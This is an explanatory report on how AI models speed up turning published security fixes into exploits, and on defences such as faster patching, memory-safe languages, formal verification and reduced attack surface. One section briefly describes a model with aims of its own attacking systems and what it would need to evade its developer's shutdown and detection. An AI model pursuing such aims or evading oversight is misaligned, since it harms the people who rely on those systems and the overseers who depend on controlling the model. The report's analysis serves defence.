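Attackers used to need weeks and scarce skills to turn a fix into an exploit. In 2017, the WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, analysed 25 N-days in 2020 and found that attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

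Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much of this time language models save. They gave six Claude models the 18 Firefox fixes. For each fix, the model received the changed code, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the JavaScript engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and did not see the private bug report or the maintainers' test for the flaw. The model first had to write an input that crashed only the old copy. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret from a file the engine could not normally access, again only on the old copy.

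A second experiment used 21 Windows kernel flaws from January and February 2026. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models worked from the compiled versions, an automatic reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's short public notices. To succeed, an exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The models had three attempts at every task in both experiments.

| Result | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
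|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws triggered, of 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox exploits | 2 | 8 |
| Windows flaws triggered, of 21 | 15 | 18 |
| Windows exploits | 0 | 8 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour, while users waited 18 days for the version with that fix. It completed all eight Firefox exploits in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model use, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.5 had triggered only 2 of the 18 Firefox flaws. Anthropic's later public models could trigger flaws much more easily, but Mythos Preview was far ahead of them at building full exploits.

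These times are best cases. For each flaw, Xiao and colleagues counted the fastest of the three attempts, and the second stage started from the fastest crash. The models were also given changes already identified as security fixes, while a real attacker has to pick these out of many ordinary changes. The Firefox exploits worked on the JavaScript engine alone, so an attacker would still have needed to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows exploits require an account on the machine. For these tests, Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards it uses on its public models.

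Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, ran a test closer to a real attack. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the open-weight model GLM 5.3 attacked the complete Firefox browser. KIberblick reports that the model received one version of Firefox, a few simple tools, and the information public on that version's release day. The model was first told to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version, and then worked without help. It had to recognise the security fixes and choose how to use them. The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded.

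GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026, at a cost of about $1,000 each. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Mozilla was already releasing a new version about once a week. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit for a version that stays current for a week has about five days to use it.

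Besides the published fixes, though, all the attacks on the most recent versions needed a separate, undisclosed flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw, which Mozilla then repaired in Firefox 159 on 27 October, and they expect the repair to make similar attacks harder. The $1,000 also excludes preparation, which brought the total cost of the Firefox work to more than $100,000. Ament and colleagues spent about as much on Chrome, but GLM 5.3 never broke into it. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded.

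### From the maker to the machine

After a fix is published, several people may have to act before it protects anyone. Suppose the flaw is in the image library that Letterbox uses. The library's developers publish a fix on day 0. The maker of Letterbox notices the fix, builds a new version with the repaired library, tests it, and releases it on day 20. A clinic's technician tries this version on a spare machine for two weeks and installs it at the next maintenance window, on day 40. Attackers could read the fix for 40 days before the clinic was protected, even though neither the maker nor the clinic was especially slow.

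Linux fixes reach users in a similar way. Many companies ship older versions of the kernel, so they have to adapt each new fix to the older code, which is called backporting. AI agents can do some of this work. Lbath and colleagues cite one agent whose kernel backports were all accepted by the maintainers.

Tools can also propose an update automatically whenever a library releases a fix. In research that Lbath and colleagues cite, software projects accepted 65% of these automated security updates, and 3% of the updates broke the build, meaning developers could no longer assemble their program. Most projects nonetheless kept outdated libraries. A broken build is only a nuisance because it stops the new version before users get it. An update that leaves a clinic unable to open its letters on Monday morning is more serious, so the clinic's technician has good reason to test it before installing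 it.

Large organisations differ widely in how long they take to install fixes. Xiao and colleagues cite Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating fleets of computers, as a fast example. It typically offers a fix to 90% of enrolled machines within seven days and forces a restart on day 11. Many organisations are far slower. Kotzias and colleagues reported in 2019 that a fix for client software, such as web browsers, can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines.

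Silent updates, which install without asking the user, shorten the wait. Lbath and colleagues cite a measurement on 8.4 million vulnerable machines in which half had the fix after 27 days with silent updates and after 41 days with manual ones. If the same proportion of the remaining machines updated every day, 10% of the silently updated machines and 22% of the others would still be vulnerable after 90 days. The last machines usually take longer than this calculation predicts. At the manual rate, 90% of machines would have the fix after about 136 days, well under the six months that Kotzias and colleagues found.

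Even 27 days is much longer than the 12 hours GLM 5.3 needed. Updates can install automatically only on a machine that is switched on, and many, including Firefox's, take effect only after a restart.

Organisations are also slow to fix flaws that attackers are known to use. Verizon, a telecommunications company that publishes research on data breaches, found that organisations had fully remediated only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. This figure may make the situation look worse than it is, because a company that has updated 99 of its 100 affected machines has removed most of the danger but has not fully remediated the flaw. Still, the remaining machine may be enough for an attacker, and organisations should have fixed these flaws first.

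Organisations tend to leave lower-priority fixes waiting because high-priority problems keep them so busy, according to Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, quoted in *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity* (Buntz, 2026). This was a reasonable use of limited time when few people could exploit a difficult flaw. It is riskier now, because the priorities partly reflect what human experts can do. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's experiment as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of these 14 and built a complete exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely.

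Some devices rarely or never get fixes. Factory controllers and medical equipment may have to run continuously, so their owners can update them only during scheduled maintenance. Other devices accept software only from their manufacturer, so the owner has to wait for an update that may never come. Suppose a clinic's scanner uses the same image library as Letterbox, and its manufacturer stopped sending updates four years ago. If the library's developers have published five security fixes a year since then, attackers can learn of about 20 flaws that the scanner may still have. Faster testing of the library makes this list grow faster.

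Owners of such devices can separate them from the rest of the network, so an attacker has to get past another barrier first. Government guidance recommends this, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of how much it helps. Xiao and colleagues expect these devices to become even more exposed as exploits get cheaper.

### Whether attacks are coming sooner

If models can build exploits within hours, attacks should start sooner after each fix. Mandiant's figures seem to show this. In 2018 and 2019, the first attack Mandiant observed on a flaw came an average of 63 days after the patch. The average fell to 5 days by 2023, and Lbath and colleagues report that Mandiant's estimate for 2025 is −7 days, meaning the first attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

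Two other measurements show no such change. VulnCheck found that the share of flaws that attackers had exploited by the day of disclosure was flat. Lbath and colleagues used the catalogue of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which lists a flaw once there is reliable evidence of an attack. The median time from a flaw's CVE record to its listing was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. The share listed on or before the day of the record stayed between 24% and 30%, without a trend.

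These results could all be right, because a few extreme cases can change a mean a lot. The table shows two invented years with ten attacked flaws each. The years differ in only one flaw, which attackers first used after 705 days in the earlier year and after 5 days in the later one.

| Invented year | Days from patch to first attack | Mean | Median | Attacked by day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | −70, −25, −5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 705 | 63 | 3.5 | 30% |
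| Later | −70, −25, −5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | −7 | 3.5 | 30% |

The mean falls by 70 days, as Mandiant's did, while the median and the share attacked by day 0 stay the same. Mandiant's real data are surely less tidy, but the mean can change while the median stays the same.

The measurements also start and end at different points. Mandiant counts from the patch to the first observed attack. Lbath and colleagues count from the public record to CISA's listing, which comes later than the attack because CISA has to gather evidence. If attackers started on day 1 instead of day 3, CISA might still list the flaw on day 4. Lbath and colleagues also included only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their record, so the attack after 705 days would not appear in their figures. A shift from very late attacks to early ones would barely change their median. VulnCheck's share stayed flat, but a constant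 share of a growing number of exploited flaws would mean more early attacks.

Mandiant's average of −7 days is poor evidence about the patch gap. An attacker who learns of a flaw from a released patch can't use it before the release, so only zero-day attacks can make the average negative. Firefox is a partial exception, because its fixes are public before the release. The figure suggests that zero-days now make up more of the attacks Mandiant counts, or that attackers use them for longer before a patch appears. AI can't explain most of the fall, because the average had already dropped to 5 days by 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software.

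The steady median is also weak evidence about the newest models, because its 2026 data covers only flaws with records published up to mid-July, and Z.ai released GLM 5.3 in August. Public exploit code took longer to appear in 2026, a median of 5 days after the record, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025. The people who publish such code may have fallen behind the growing number of records, and attackers usually keep their own exploits private. Lbath and colleagues conclude that either defenders have kept up so far, or attackers do not yet use AI at scale or in ways that the catalogues capture, but their data can't show which.

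### Keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready

A software maker can delay publication until a fix is ready, but this protects users only if attackers don't find the flaw in the meantime. In October 2026, attackers apparently did find such a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers of about 69% of websites whose server language outsiders can identify. According to Hacktron's *php2shell*, security researcher Ryan Austin found two critical flaws in PHP with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and worked with its maintainers on a fix. Lbath and colleagues note that three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy (the embargo) ended.

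One case isn't enough to estimate a new rate of rediscovery, especially one that drew attention partly because three honest parties found the same flaw independently. But it shows that maintainers can no longer assume a reported flaw is safe from attack until the fix comes out. The attackers may also have found the flaw themselves, or somebody may have leaked it.

The disclosure caused wide alarm, and Japan's prime minister was among those who urged people to update. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as part of a run of critical disclosures that became known as "Black October". The damage seems to have been smaller than many feared. In the days after publication, defenders saw a lot of scanning and many attempted attacks, but no convincing public evidence of large-scale break-ins emerged. Hacktron, which sells AI security testing, thinks this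 is partly because adapting the exploit to each target takes considerable skill. On 26 October, CISA's catalogue still listed neither flaw. An attempted attack before publication can therefore be missing from the data on attack speed, at least for a while.

The Linux kernel developers have gone further in response to such collisions, and now ask finders to treat any flaw found with AI as already public. If an attacker with the same tools can probably find the flaw too, secrecy mainly hides it from people who could help. When a report is public, later finders can see that the flaw has already been reported, any developer can write the fix, and companies that supply Linux can start preparing their updates at once.

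A public report tells every attacker about the flaw before a fix exists, including attackers who have no good model of their own. This does little harm if others would have found the flaw anyway with a cheap public model, but much more if the finder used a model that few people have. OpenAI used an unreleased model for its kernel search in October, so outsiders would have had more trouble repeating its discoveries. A rule based on how easily others could find the flaw would fit the evidence better than one based on whether the finder used AI. But it would be harder to apply, because a maintainer who receives a report usually can't tell how many other people could have produced it.

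For browsers, Ament and colleagues recommend more secrecy. They want browser makers to keep security fixes out of the public code until they are ready to ship, to move fixes from test versions to the main release faster, and to avoid publishing fixes at the same time for flaws that an attacker could combine. This advice suits Firefox because Mozilla makes the browser and delivers updates directly to its users, so it could hold back a fix for a few days and then send it to nearly everyone. The Linux kernel's developers can't update most Linux machines directly. They would have to share a secret fix with many suppliers and device makers before it could protect most users, which would make a leak more likely.

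## New flaws in new code, and ways to remove whole classes

Even if every clinic installed every fix on the day it came out, Letterbox would keep gaining flaws, because its maker keeps adding features and some of the new code is flawed. The number of flaws that remain therefore depends on both how fast new ones appear and how fast testing and repair remove them.

### Where the remainder settles

Suppose developers add 100 exploitable flaws to Letterbox every year. At the end of each year, a round of testing and repair removes 80% of all the flaws present, old and new. Let R be the number left after a round. By the next round there are R + 100 flaws, and a fifth of them survive it. The remainder stops changing when:

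R = 0.2 × (R + 100)

This gives R = 25. Between rounds the number of flaws rises to 125, and the next round removes 100, as many as the developers added. If they add 200 a year instead, the remainder doubles to 50. In general, if developers add a flaws a year and each round removes a share p, the remainder settles at a(1 − p)/p.

The table shows how many flaws are left after each yearly round if Letterbox starts with 1,000.

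| Round | 100 new a year, 80% of all removed | 200 new a year, 80% of all removed | 100 new a year, a fifth of them unrecognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 240 | 220 |
| 2 | 64 | 88 | 240 |
| 3 | 33 | 58 | 260 |
| 4 | 27 | 52 | 280 |
| 5 | 25 | 50 | 300 |

In the first two columns, the 1,000 old flaws hardly matter after a few years, and the new ones determine the result. In the last column, the tester removes every flaw it can recognise but never recognises a fifth of them, perhaps those that are missing access checks. Its first round removes 880 flaws, as in the first column. After that, the number of flaws it can't recognise grows by 20 a year without levelling off. Real agents are probably somewhere between these two cases, because the flaws that survive one round tend to be harder to find in the next.

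The 80% is also generous, because a flaw counts as removed only once users have installed the fix. On Anthropic's dashboard, 12% of the reported flaws had a known patch in November. If a project removed 12% of its flaws each year, the remainder in the example would settle at about 733, though the dashboard's figure isn't a yearly rate.

More frequent rounds of testing would help a lot. If developers add 25 flaws a quarter and each quarterly round removes 80% of those present, about 6 remain after each round. This would work only if maintainers repaired the flaws and users installed the fixes within the same quarter.

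### How many new flaws arrive

The number of new flaws is the number of new lines of code multiplied by the flaws per line. AI affects both, perhaps in opposite directions. If AI-written code had half as many flaws per line as human-written code but a team produced three times as much code, the team would add 50% more flaws than before.

As for the amount of code, Torvalds estimates that recent Linux kernel releases had about 20% more commits. If the number of flaws per commit stayed the same, the remainder in the example would rise from 25 to 30, and testing would have to remove about 83% of the flaws instead of 80% to bring it back to 25. Some of the extra commits are fixes, though, so the number of new flaws probably grew by less than 20%. The kernel's maintainers also review everything they accept, so a company that lets agents write most of its code could see a much larger increase.

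The number of flaws per line is harder to determine. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for vulnerabilities in AI-written code that had passed its tests. They gave seven agent frameworks 150 Python tasks, of which 85 required writing a secure version of insecure code and 65 required repairing a published vulnerability. Some frameworks used a single agent, and others divided the work among several agents with roles such as engineer and reviewer.

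This produced 1,030 usable runs. If the code parsed and passed the available tests, the researchers ran Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for insecure patterns. They also calculated a risk score, which rose when outside input and a dangerous operation appeared in the same patch. One researcher read every patch that either check flagged, and a second reviewed some of them. They confirmed that 170 patches were vulnerable, or about one run in six.

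In about 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a necessary protection. In 36 it added an incomplete one, and in 52 it introduced a new vulnerability. In one task, a program built a system command from text that an outsider could supply. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables but kept the unsafe call. The tests passed because they used only harmless text.

One in six is a poor estimate of the flaw rate in code that AI writes today, because every run used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now very old model, and every task started from insecure code. The checks also looked for known patterns, so they would probably have missed a flaw like the one in Letterbox's letter page. No human developers attempted the same tasks, so the result doesn't show whether AI makes the problem worse. The study of Llama 3.3 did include that comparison, but its model is just as outdated. A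 more useful study would compare flaws per line between a current agent and developers working on the same tasks, with someone checking both for logic flaws.

Bai and colleagues saw similar insecure solutions in different frameworks, a result that may also hold for newer models. They suggest that the shared model, prompts or tasks may be responsible. If a popular model often writes the same insecure code, one flaw could turn up in thousands of unrelated programs. An attacker who knows the pattern could search for it across those programs, but a defender could also write a single rule to detect it.

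### Whether checks before release keep pace

A flaw that reviewers catch before release never reaches a user. In the test of nine agents on 265 flaws, the best agent found 78%. If Letterbox's developers write 100 flaws a year and an agent reviewing every change catches the same share, 22 get through. If the developers write 200, 44 get through, even if the company pays for twice as much reviewing. To keep the number at 22, the agent would have to catch 89% of the flaws. More computing lets agents review more code, but it raises the share of flaws they catch only if extra passes over the same code find flaws that earlier passes missed.

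The reviewer may also have the same weaknesses as the writer. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, the reviewing agents did not stop any of the 170 confirmed failures. This is partly by definition, because the 170 exclude any flaw that a reviewer noticed and had repaired. But the reviewers ran on the same model as the agents that wrote the code, so it isn't surprising that they accepted some of those agents' mistakes.

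Agents can also check code while somebody is writing it. Anthropic has released a plugin that scans each edit and commit, and its internal use reduced security-related comments on proposed changes by 30 to 40%, according to OffSeq's *Anthropic Releases New Claude Sandbox, Security Guidance Plugin*. If new flaws fell by as much, the number left in the example would drop from 25 to between 15 and 18. But flaws that both the plugin and the reviewers miss produce no comments, so the figure doesn't show how many reached users.

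These results don't yet show whether checks before release are keeping pace. The checks clearly remove many flaws, but they would have to remove a larger share as the amount of code grows. Repairs are also new code, and some are defective. People also have to keep understanding the program, which is Mozilla's condition for expecting its flaws to run out.

### Memory-safe languages

Developers can also write programs in ways that rule out a whole class of flaws, so nobody has to find them one by one. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 proposed ways to reduce the danger from AI-discovered flaws. Established secure design practices had the best support, and proposals built on language models had been measured the least.

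One established practice is to use a memory-safe language. In C, developers have to remember to add length checks like the one missing from Letterbox's photo routine. A memory-safe language makes this check automatically, so a photo name of 500 characters causes an error instead of overwriting other data. Rust, a memory-safe language that often replaces C, also tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory, and its compiler rejects programs that might use memory after releasing it.

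Android is the best-known example. By Google's count, memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025. Google achieved this mostly by writing new code in memory-safe languages, and left much of the old code unchanged. This fits the stock-and-flow example, in which old flaws matter less over time once fewer new ones are added.

A falling share doesn't show how far the number of memory-safety flaws fell. Suppose Android had 76 memory-safety flaws and 24 others in 2019. A share of 20% in 2025 would mean 6 memory-safety flaws if the others stayed at 24, or 12 if the others doubled to 48. Either way, the number would have fallen by more than 80%. For it not to have fallen at all, the other flaws would have had to increase from 24 to 304.

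How much this reduces the remainder depends on which flaws testing already removes. Anthropic notes that memory corruption is easier for an agent to confirm than a logic error. Suppose that 60 of Letterbox's 100 new flaws a year are memory-safety flaws and 40 are logic flaws, and that yearly testing removes 90% of the first kind and 50% of the second. After each round, about 7 memory-safety flaws and 40 logic flaws remain. A memory-safe language that prevented all 60 would cut new flaws by 60% but the remainder by only about 14%, from 47 to 40.

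That calculation somewhat understates the benefit of memory safety. Just before each round, when the most flaws are present, the total would fall from about 147 to 80. Memory-safety flaws also often let an attacker take control of the program, which many logic flaws do not. Preventing a flaw also avoids the need for a report, patch or update, so it adds nothing to a maintainer's backlog and leaves no patch gap.

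Switching to a memory-safe language such as Go does not remove logic flaws. Trail of Bits's listed findings for go-jose, a Go library for signed and encrypted messages, include accepting signatures made with weaker cryptography than the message specified and accepting a forged signature when the message contained a malformed key. Neither is a memory error. Some memory errors can remain too. Rust lets developers switch off part of its checking in marked "unsafe" sections, which they need for tasks such as controlling hardware. The checks also depend on the compiler, in which Anthropic's agents have found flaws.

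### Translating old code

Old C code keeps its memory-safety flaws until somebody finds them or replaces the code. Rewriting a large program by hand takes years, so in 2024 DARPA started a programme called TRACTOR to translate C into Rust automatically. A rule-based translator can convert each C operation into its nearest Rust equivalent, but much of the result ends up in unsafe sections, so the translation adds little safety. A language model can reorganise the code to fit Rust's rules, but it may change what the program does.

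Developers can check a translation with differential testing, which compares how the old and new versions behave on the same inputs. A faithful translation keeps the old version's logic flaws, and this testing doesn't reveal them. If both versions of Letterbox show a patient a stranger's letter, there is no difference to report, so the translation passes. The 500-character photo name should produce a difference, because the old version overwrites memory and the new one reports an error. Someone therefore has to decide which differences are repairs and which are mistakes.

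Translating a program also replaces all of its code with new code. If people and fuzzers have searched the old version for 20 years, the translation may remove a few remaining memory-safety flaws and add new logic flaws. Translation looks most worthwhile for code that reads untrusted files or messages, where memory-safety flaws are common and dangerous. To test this convincingly, researchers could translate several such programs, keep searching both versions with the same agents for a few years, and count the severe flaws in each.

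### Formal verification

A fuzzer can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. There are about 10¹⁵⁴ possible 64-byte photo names, too many for any computer to test. Formal verification covers them all with a mathematical proof. Someone first writes a specification, which states exactly what the program must do or never do, such as "the photo routine never writes outside its 64 characters". A person or a model then writes a proof that this holds for every permitted input. A separate program called a proof checker examines each step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong, so nobody has to trust the model.

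Formal verification used to be difficult because of the labour it required. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Models can now do much of this work. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced proofs for 239 entry points (routines through which other programs use a library) in 123 open-source libraries, according to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report by the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина. Claude converted existing fuzzing tests into specifications and then proved that the entry points would not crash on inputs within stated limits.

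The proofs total about 180 million lines, and a typical one has about 600,000, three times as many as the whole proof for seL4. Their length matters less than it used to, because a program called Rocq, not a person, checks them. seL4's proof establishes much more than the absence of crashes, so the total length doesn't mean that Claude did 900 times as much useful work.

The attempt also turned up hundreds of bugs that ordinary testing had missed. One of them, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. A fuzzer would rarely try an input that large, but a proof has to cover every size the specification allows.

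The proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time, so they don't address race conditions. They apply to code that runs in a model of Linux and is compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few servers or phones use. Because the proofs are about compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler, but a version for another processor needs its own proof. A proof that Letterbox never crashes would not rule out the letter flaw.

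A proof can rule out a flaw that lets the wrong person read a clinic's letter if the specification includes the clinic's rule about who may read it. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz describes several new companies that want to use AI to verify ordinary software, and notes that someone must first specify how each program should behave. Designers can't foresee everything that happens once people use a program.

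An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much written rules help in finding bugs, even without a formal proof. According to Pogorelec, Claude Mythos 5 searched for 21 known logic bugs in four libraries. When it had to work out the intended rules from the source code, it found 11 bugs by reviewing the code and 8 by trying to write an informal proof that the code was correct. When researchers supplied the rules, it found 20 by review and 21 by informal proof. Both sets of results may be too high, because later models in the same family could recall most of the older bugs. The researchers also knew which rule each bug broke, whereas a developer who writes rules before anyone has found a bug may leave out the rule that the bug breaks.

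Even a good specification covers only part of the code that runs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt to break a verified version of zlib, a data compression library. In 105 million runs, the fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found two bugs outside it, including a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. This is a very good result for the verified code, but an attacker could still use the runtime flaw. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) argues that makers of verified software should say exactly what they proved and what they assumed. His company, Cryspen, has started rewriting its documentation to do so.

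### Removing reachable code

Developers can also protect users from undiscovered flaws by making the flawed code harder to reach. Suppose Letterbox's web server accepts the nightly hospital files before checking who sent them. Anyone on the internet can then attack the routine that reads those files. If the maker moves the check ahead of the routine, the routine's flaws remain, but only the hospital can reach them.

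Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) reports that Anthropic tried this with Claude on 25 open-source projects, and Claude reported 493 issues. Eleven of the projects were supposed to restrict functions to logged-in users, but in all eleven, people could reach code that the developers had not meant to expose without logging in. These exposures were not exploitable on their own, but they increased the amount of code in which someone who had not logged in could exploit a flaw.

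The settings produced some of the most serious findings. The projects had more than 17,000 options in total, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. Claude found 162 risky combinations that the programs accepted without a warning, and 94 of these switched off a protection. In four projects, for example, an administrator could block a computer by name, but the block worked only if another setting was on. With that setting off, the server compared the name with the computer's numeric address. These never matched, so the blocked computer could connect. Other methods would probably miss this flaw because the program doesn't crash, a memory-safe language would behave the same way, and each setting works correctly on its own.

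The main example is OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Claude found about 4,500 lines of experimental cryptographic code that anyone could reach without logging in, even if the administrator had excluded that type of cryptography. The server processed a visitor's key before checking whether it allowed that kind of key. OpenSSH moved the check earlier in version 10.5, and its release notes credit Christopher Paul Rohlf of Anthropic with the suggestion.

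The first repair was incomplete because strangers could still reach some of the code by lying about the type of key or by using certificates. After further changes in version 10.6, strangers could reach about a fifth less of OpenSSH's own code in a default build, Help Net Security reports. If flaws were spread evenly, about a fifth of those that strangers could use would now be out of reach, including flaws that no model can yet find. The real benefit may be larger, since experimental code has had less testing. But nobody had to find a vulnerability in the removed code, so there is no count of flaws to confirm the benefit.

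Restricting code can break a program for people who depend on it. Claude therefore runs the project's own tests and a set of outside tests on both the original and each modified version, and the results must match exactly. If a change would affect people who use unusual settings, a person decides whether to make it. Anthropic is adding the method to OSS Scanner, the service that already scans curl.

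Flaws will survive in code that strangers have to be able to reach. Root.cz's *OpenSSH 10.6p2 řeší kritickou zranitelnost systémů s musl libc*, a Czech news report, describes a critical flaw in password logins on some Linux systems. OpenSSH's developers had to work around it soon after the reduction, though they traced the cause to software outside their project. A server has to process a password before it knows who sent it, so the developers can't put that step behind a login. Administrators could make the flaw unreachable by switching off password logins and using keys instead, and the developers told those on affected systems to do this immediately.

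## How a malicious model could exploit what remains

Flaws that survive testing, repair and redesign do harm only when someone exploits them. A person may direct a model to do this, usually for money or for a government, or a model could attack in pursuit of aims that nobody gave it. These two kinds of malicious model need different things.

### What each kind of attacker needs

Criminals need a capable model that won't refuse, computers to run it on, a target, and a way to turn access into money. They already have much of this. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, a post on Substack, describes a criminal economy with brokers who sell access to networks, payment channels, and markets for attack tools. It argues that no single task limits most of these groups, so they would gain most from private agents that help with many tasks. A government agency usually cares more about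 particular targets and staying unnoticed.

It is becoming easier for attackers to get access to AI models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that they use professional-grade intermediary software and automated account sign-ups to get anonymous access to premium models. The developer of a premium model can still notice the misuse and close the account, which isn't possible once someone has downloaded an open-weight model.

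A model with aims of its own doesn't need buyers for stolen data, but it lacks things that a criminal starts with: computers that its developer won't switch off, a connection to outside systems, and time before anyone notices. Companies often give agents passwords and source code for their ordinary work, though, and an agent that has the administrator's password for Letterbox doesn't need a vulnerability in it.

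### The chance of finding a way in

An attacker doesn't have to find most of the remaining flaws. Suppose k exploitable flaws remain in Letterbox, and an attacker has a chance p of finding each one in the time available. If the finds are independent, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 5%, the 25 flaws left in the previous section's example give the attacker a 72% chance. If only 5 flaws remain, the chance is 23%. Removing four fifths of the flaws therefore cuts the risk by about two thirds.

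Suppose the clinic keeps its letters on a separate machine, and an attacker has to break through three barriers to reach them. Dividing a system so that breaking into one part doesn't open the others is called compartmentalisation. If each barrier has 25 flaws of its own, the attacker's chance is 0.72³, or about 38%. With 5 flaws in each, it is about 1%. This reduction in flaws cuts the risk by 97%, compared with two thirds for a single barrier, so testing is worth much more in a system with several independent barriers.

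Real networks usually offer more than one route. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) calls this structure an "OR-of-ANDs", because every step on a route has to work but the attacker needs only one route. If ten separate routes each had three barriers with 5 flaws, the attacker's chance would rise from about 1% to 11%. Trying more targets also raises the chance of success. If each clinic has only one such route, a spy who wants one particular clinic's letters has about a 1% chance, while a criminal who will accept any clinic and tries 100 of them has a roughly 70% chance of getting into at least one.

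### When barriers share a weakness

These figures depend on the barriers being independent. Suppose all three use the same login library, and one flaw in it opens all of them. The last column of the table shows the attacker's chance when each barrier's flaws include this shared one.

| Flaws in each barrier | Chance of finding each flaw | One barrier | Three independent barriers | Three barriers with one shared flaw |
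|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5% | 72% | 38% | 39% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 1% | 6% |
| 25 | 20% | over 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% | 30% | 36% |

The shared flaw makes little difference when each barrier has many other flaws, but when each has only 5, it makes a successful attack about five times as likely. An organisation that has already removed many flaws from its software therefore has the most to gain from looking for shared components. In the lower rows, the attacker switches to a model that is four times as likely to find each flaw, and the attack then has a 30% chance of success even against three independent barriers with 5 flaws each.

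Barriers can also fail together without sharing any code, because the same attacker tries all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the attacker's model is no better than the one the clinic used for testing and finds none of the remaining flaws. Otherwise, the model is better and has a 10% chance of finding each flaw. The average chance per flaw is still 5%, but with 5 flaws in each of three barriers, the chance of breaking all three rises from 1.2% to 3.4%. This is because a model that can break one barrier is more likely to break the others.

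Using different software for each barrier should help, but less so if the same kind of model wrote all of it. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three versions of a program, all written by language models, achieved 43% of the reliability gain that fully independent versions would have achieved.

Some evidence from real software suggests that compartmentalisation works. Chrome's Site Isolation feature runs different websites in separate processes so that one site can't easily read another's data. According to Lbath and colleagues, it covers 94 flaws of this kind reported from 2014 to 2018, and such reports fell from 9 to 2 in six months. These numbers are small, and Chrome's own developers measured them.

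Detection can stop an attacker who has already found a flaw. If the clinic has an even chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each barrier, the 38% falls to about 5%, and the 1% to about 0.1%. But in one test that Lbath and colleagues cite, language models sorting security alerts missed at least 40% of those that came from real attacks. A vendor reports 80% precision for its own system over 120 days, but precision doesn't measure how many attacks the system missed. In the literature that Lbath and colleagues reviewed, nobody had tested any of these defences against an attacker that used a language model.

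### Whether more searching favours the defender

In these calculations, the number of flaws stays fixed while the attacker searches. In reality, the defender searches too, and better models help both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, worked out what should happen as both sides search harder.

Let N be the number of flaws in a program. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, where neither number can exceed N. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found it. If the two sides' finds are unrelated, the defender will have found a share D/N of the attacker's flaws, which leaves the attacker with:

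A × (N − D) / N

The middle column of the table applies this formula to a program with 100 flaws when both sides find the same number. The last column is a variation in which the defender fixes only 40% of the flaws it finds, so the attacker can still use the rest.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if the defender fixes all its finds | Usable if the defender fixes 40% |
|---|---|---|
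| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 25 | 19 | 23 |
| 50 | 25 | 40 |
| 75 | 19 | 53 |
| 100 | 0 | 60 |

At first the two sides rarely find the same flaw, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. Past the halfway point, the defender covers so much of the program that further searching by both sides leaves the attacker with fewer usable flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe predicted that, all else being equal, automated discovery would help attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run.

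Older evidence puts defenders near the top of the table. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes a model by Katie Moussouris, a specialist in bug bounties, in which the flaws found by attackers and defenders overlapped by 9% in young software and only 0.8% in mature software. At 0.8%, if both sides found twice as many flaws, the attacker would have nearly twice as many usable ones. But these figures date from before AI agents, and people who use similar AI models tend to find the same flaws, as the duplicate reports sent to Linux maintainers showed. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that such overlap favours the defender, who is then more likely to have already found the attacker's flaws.

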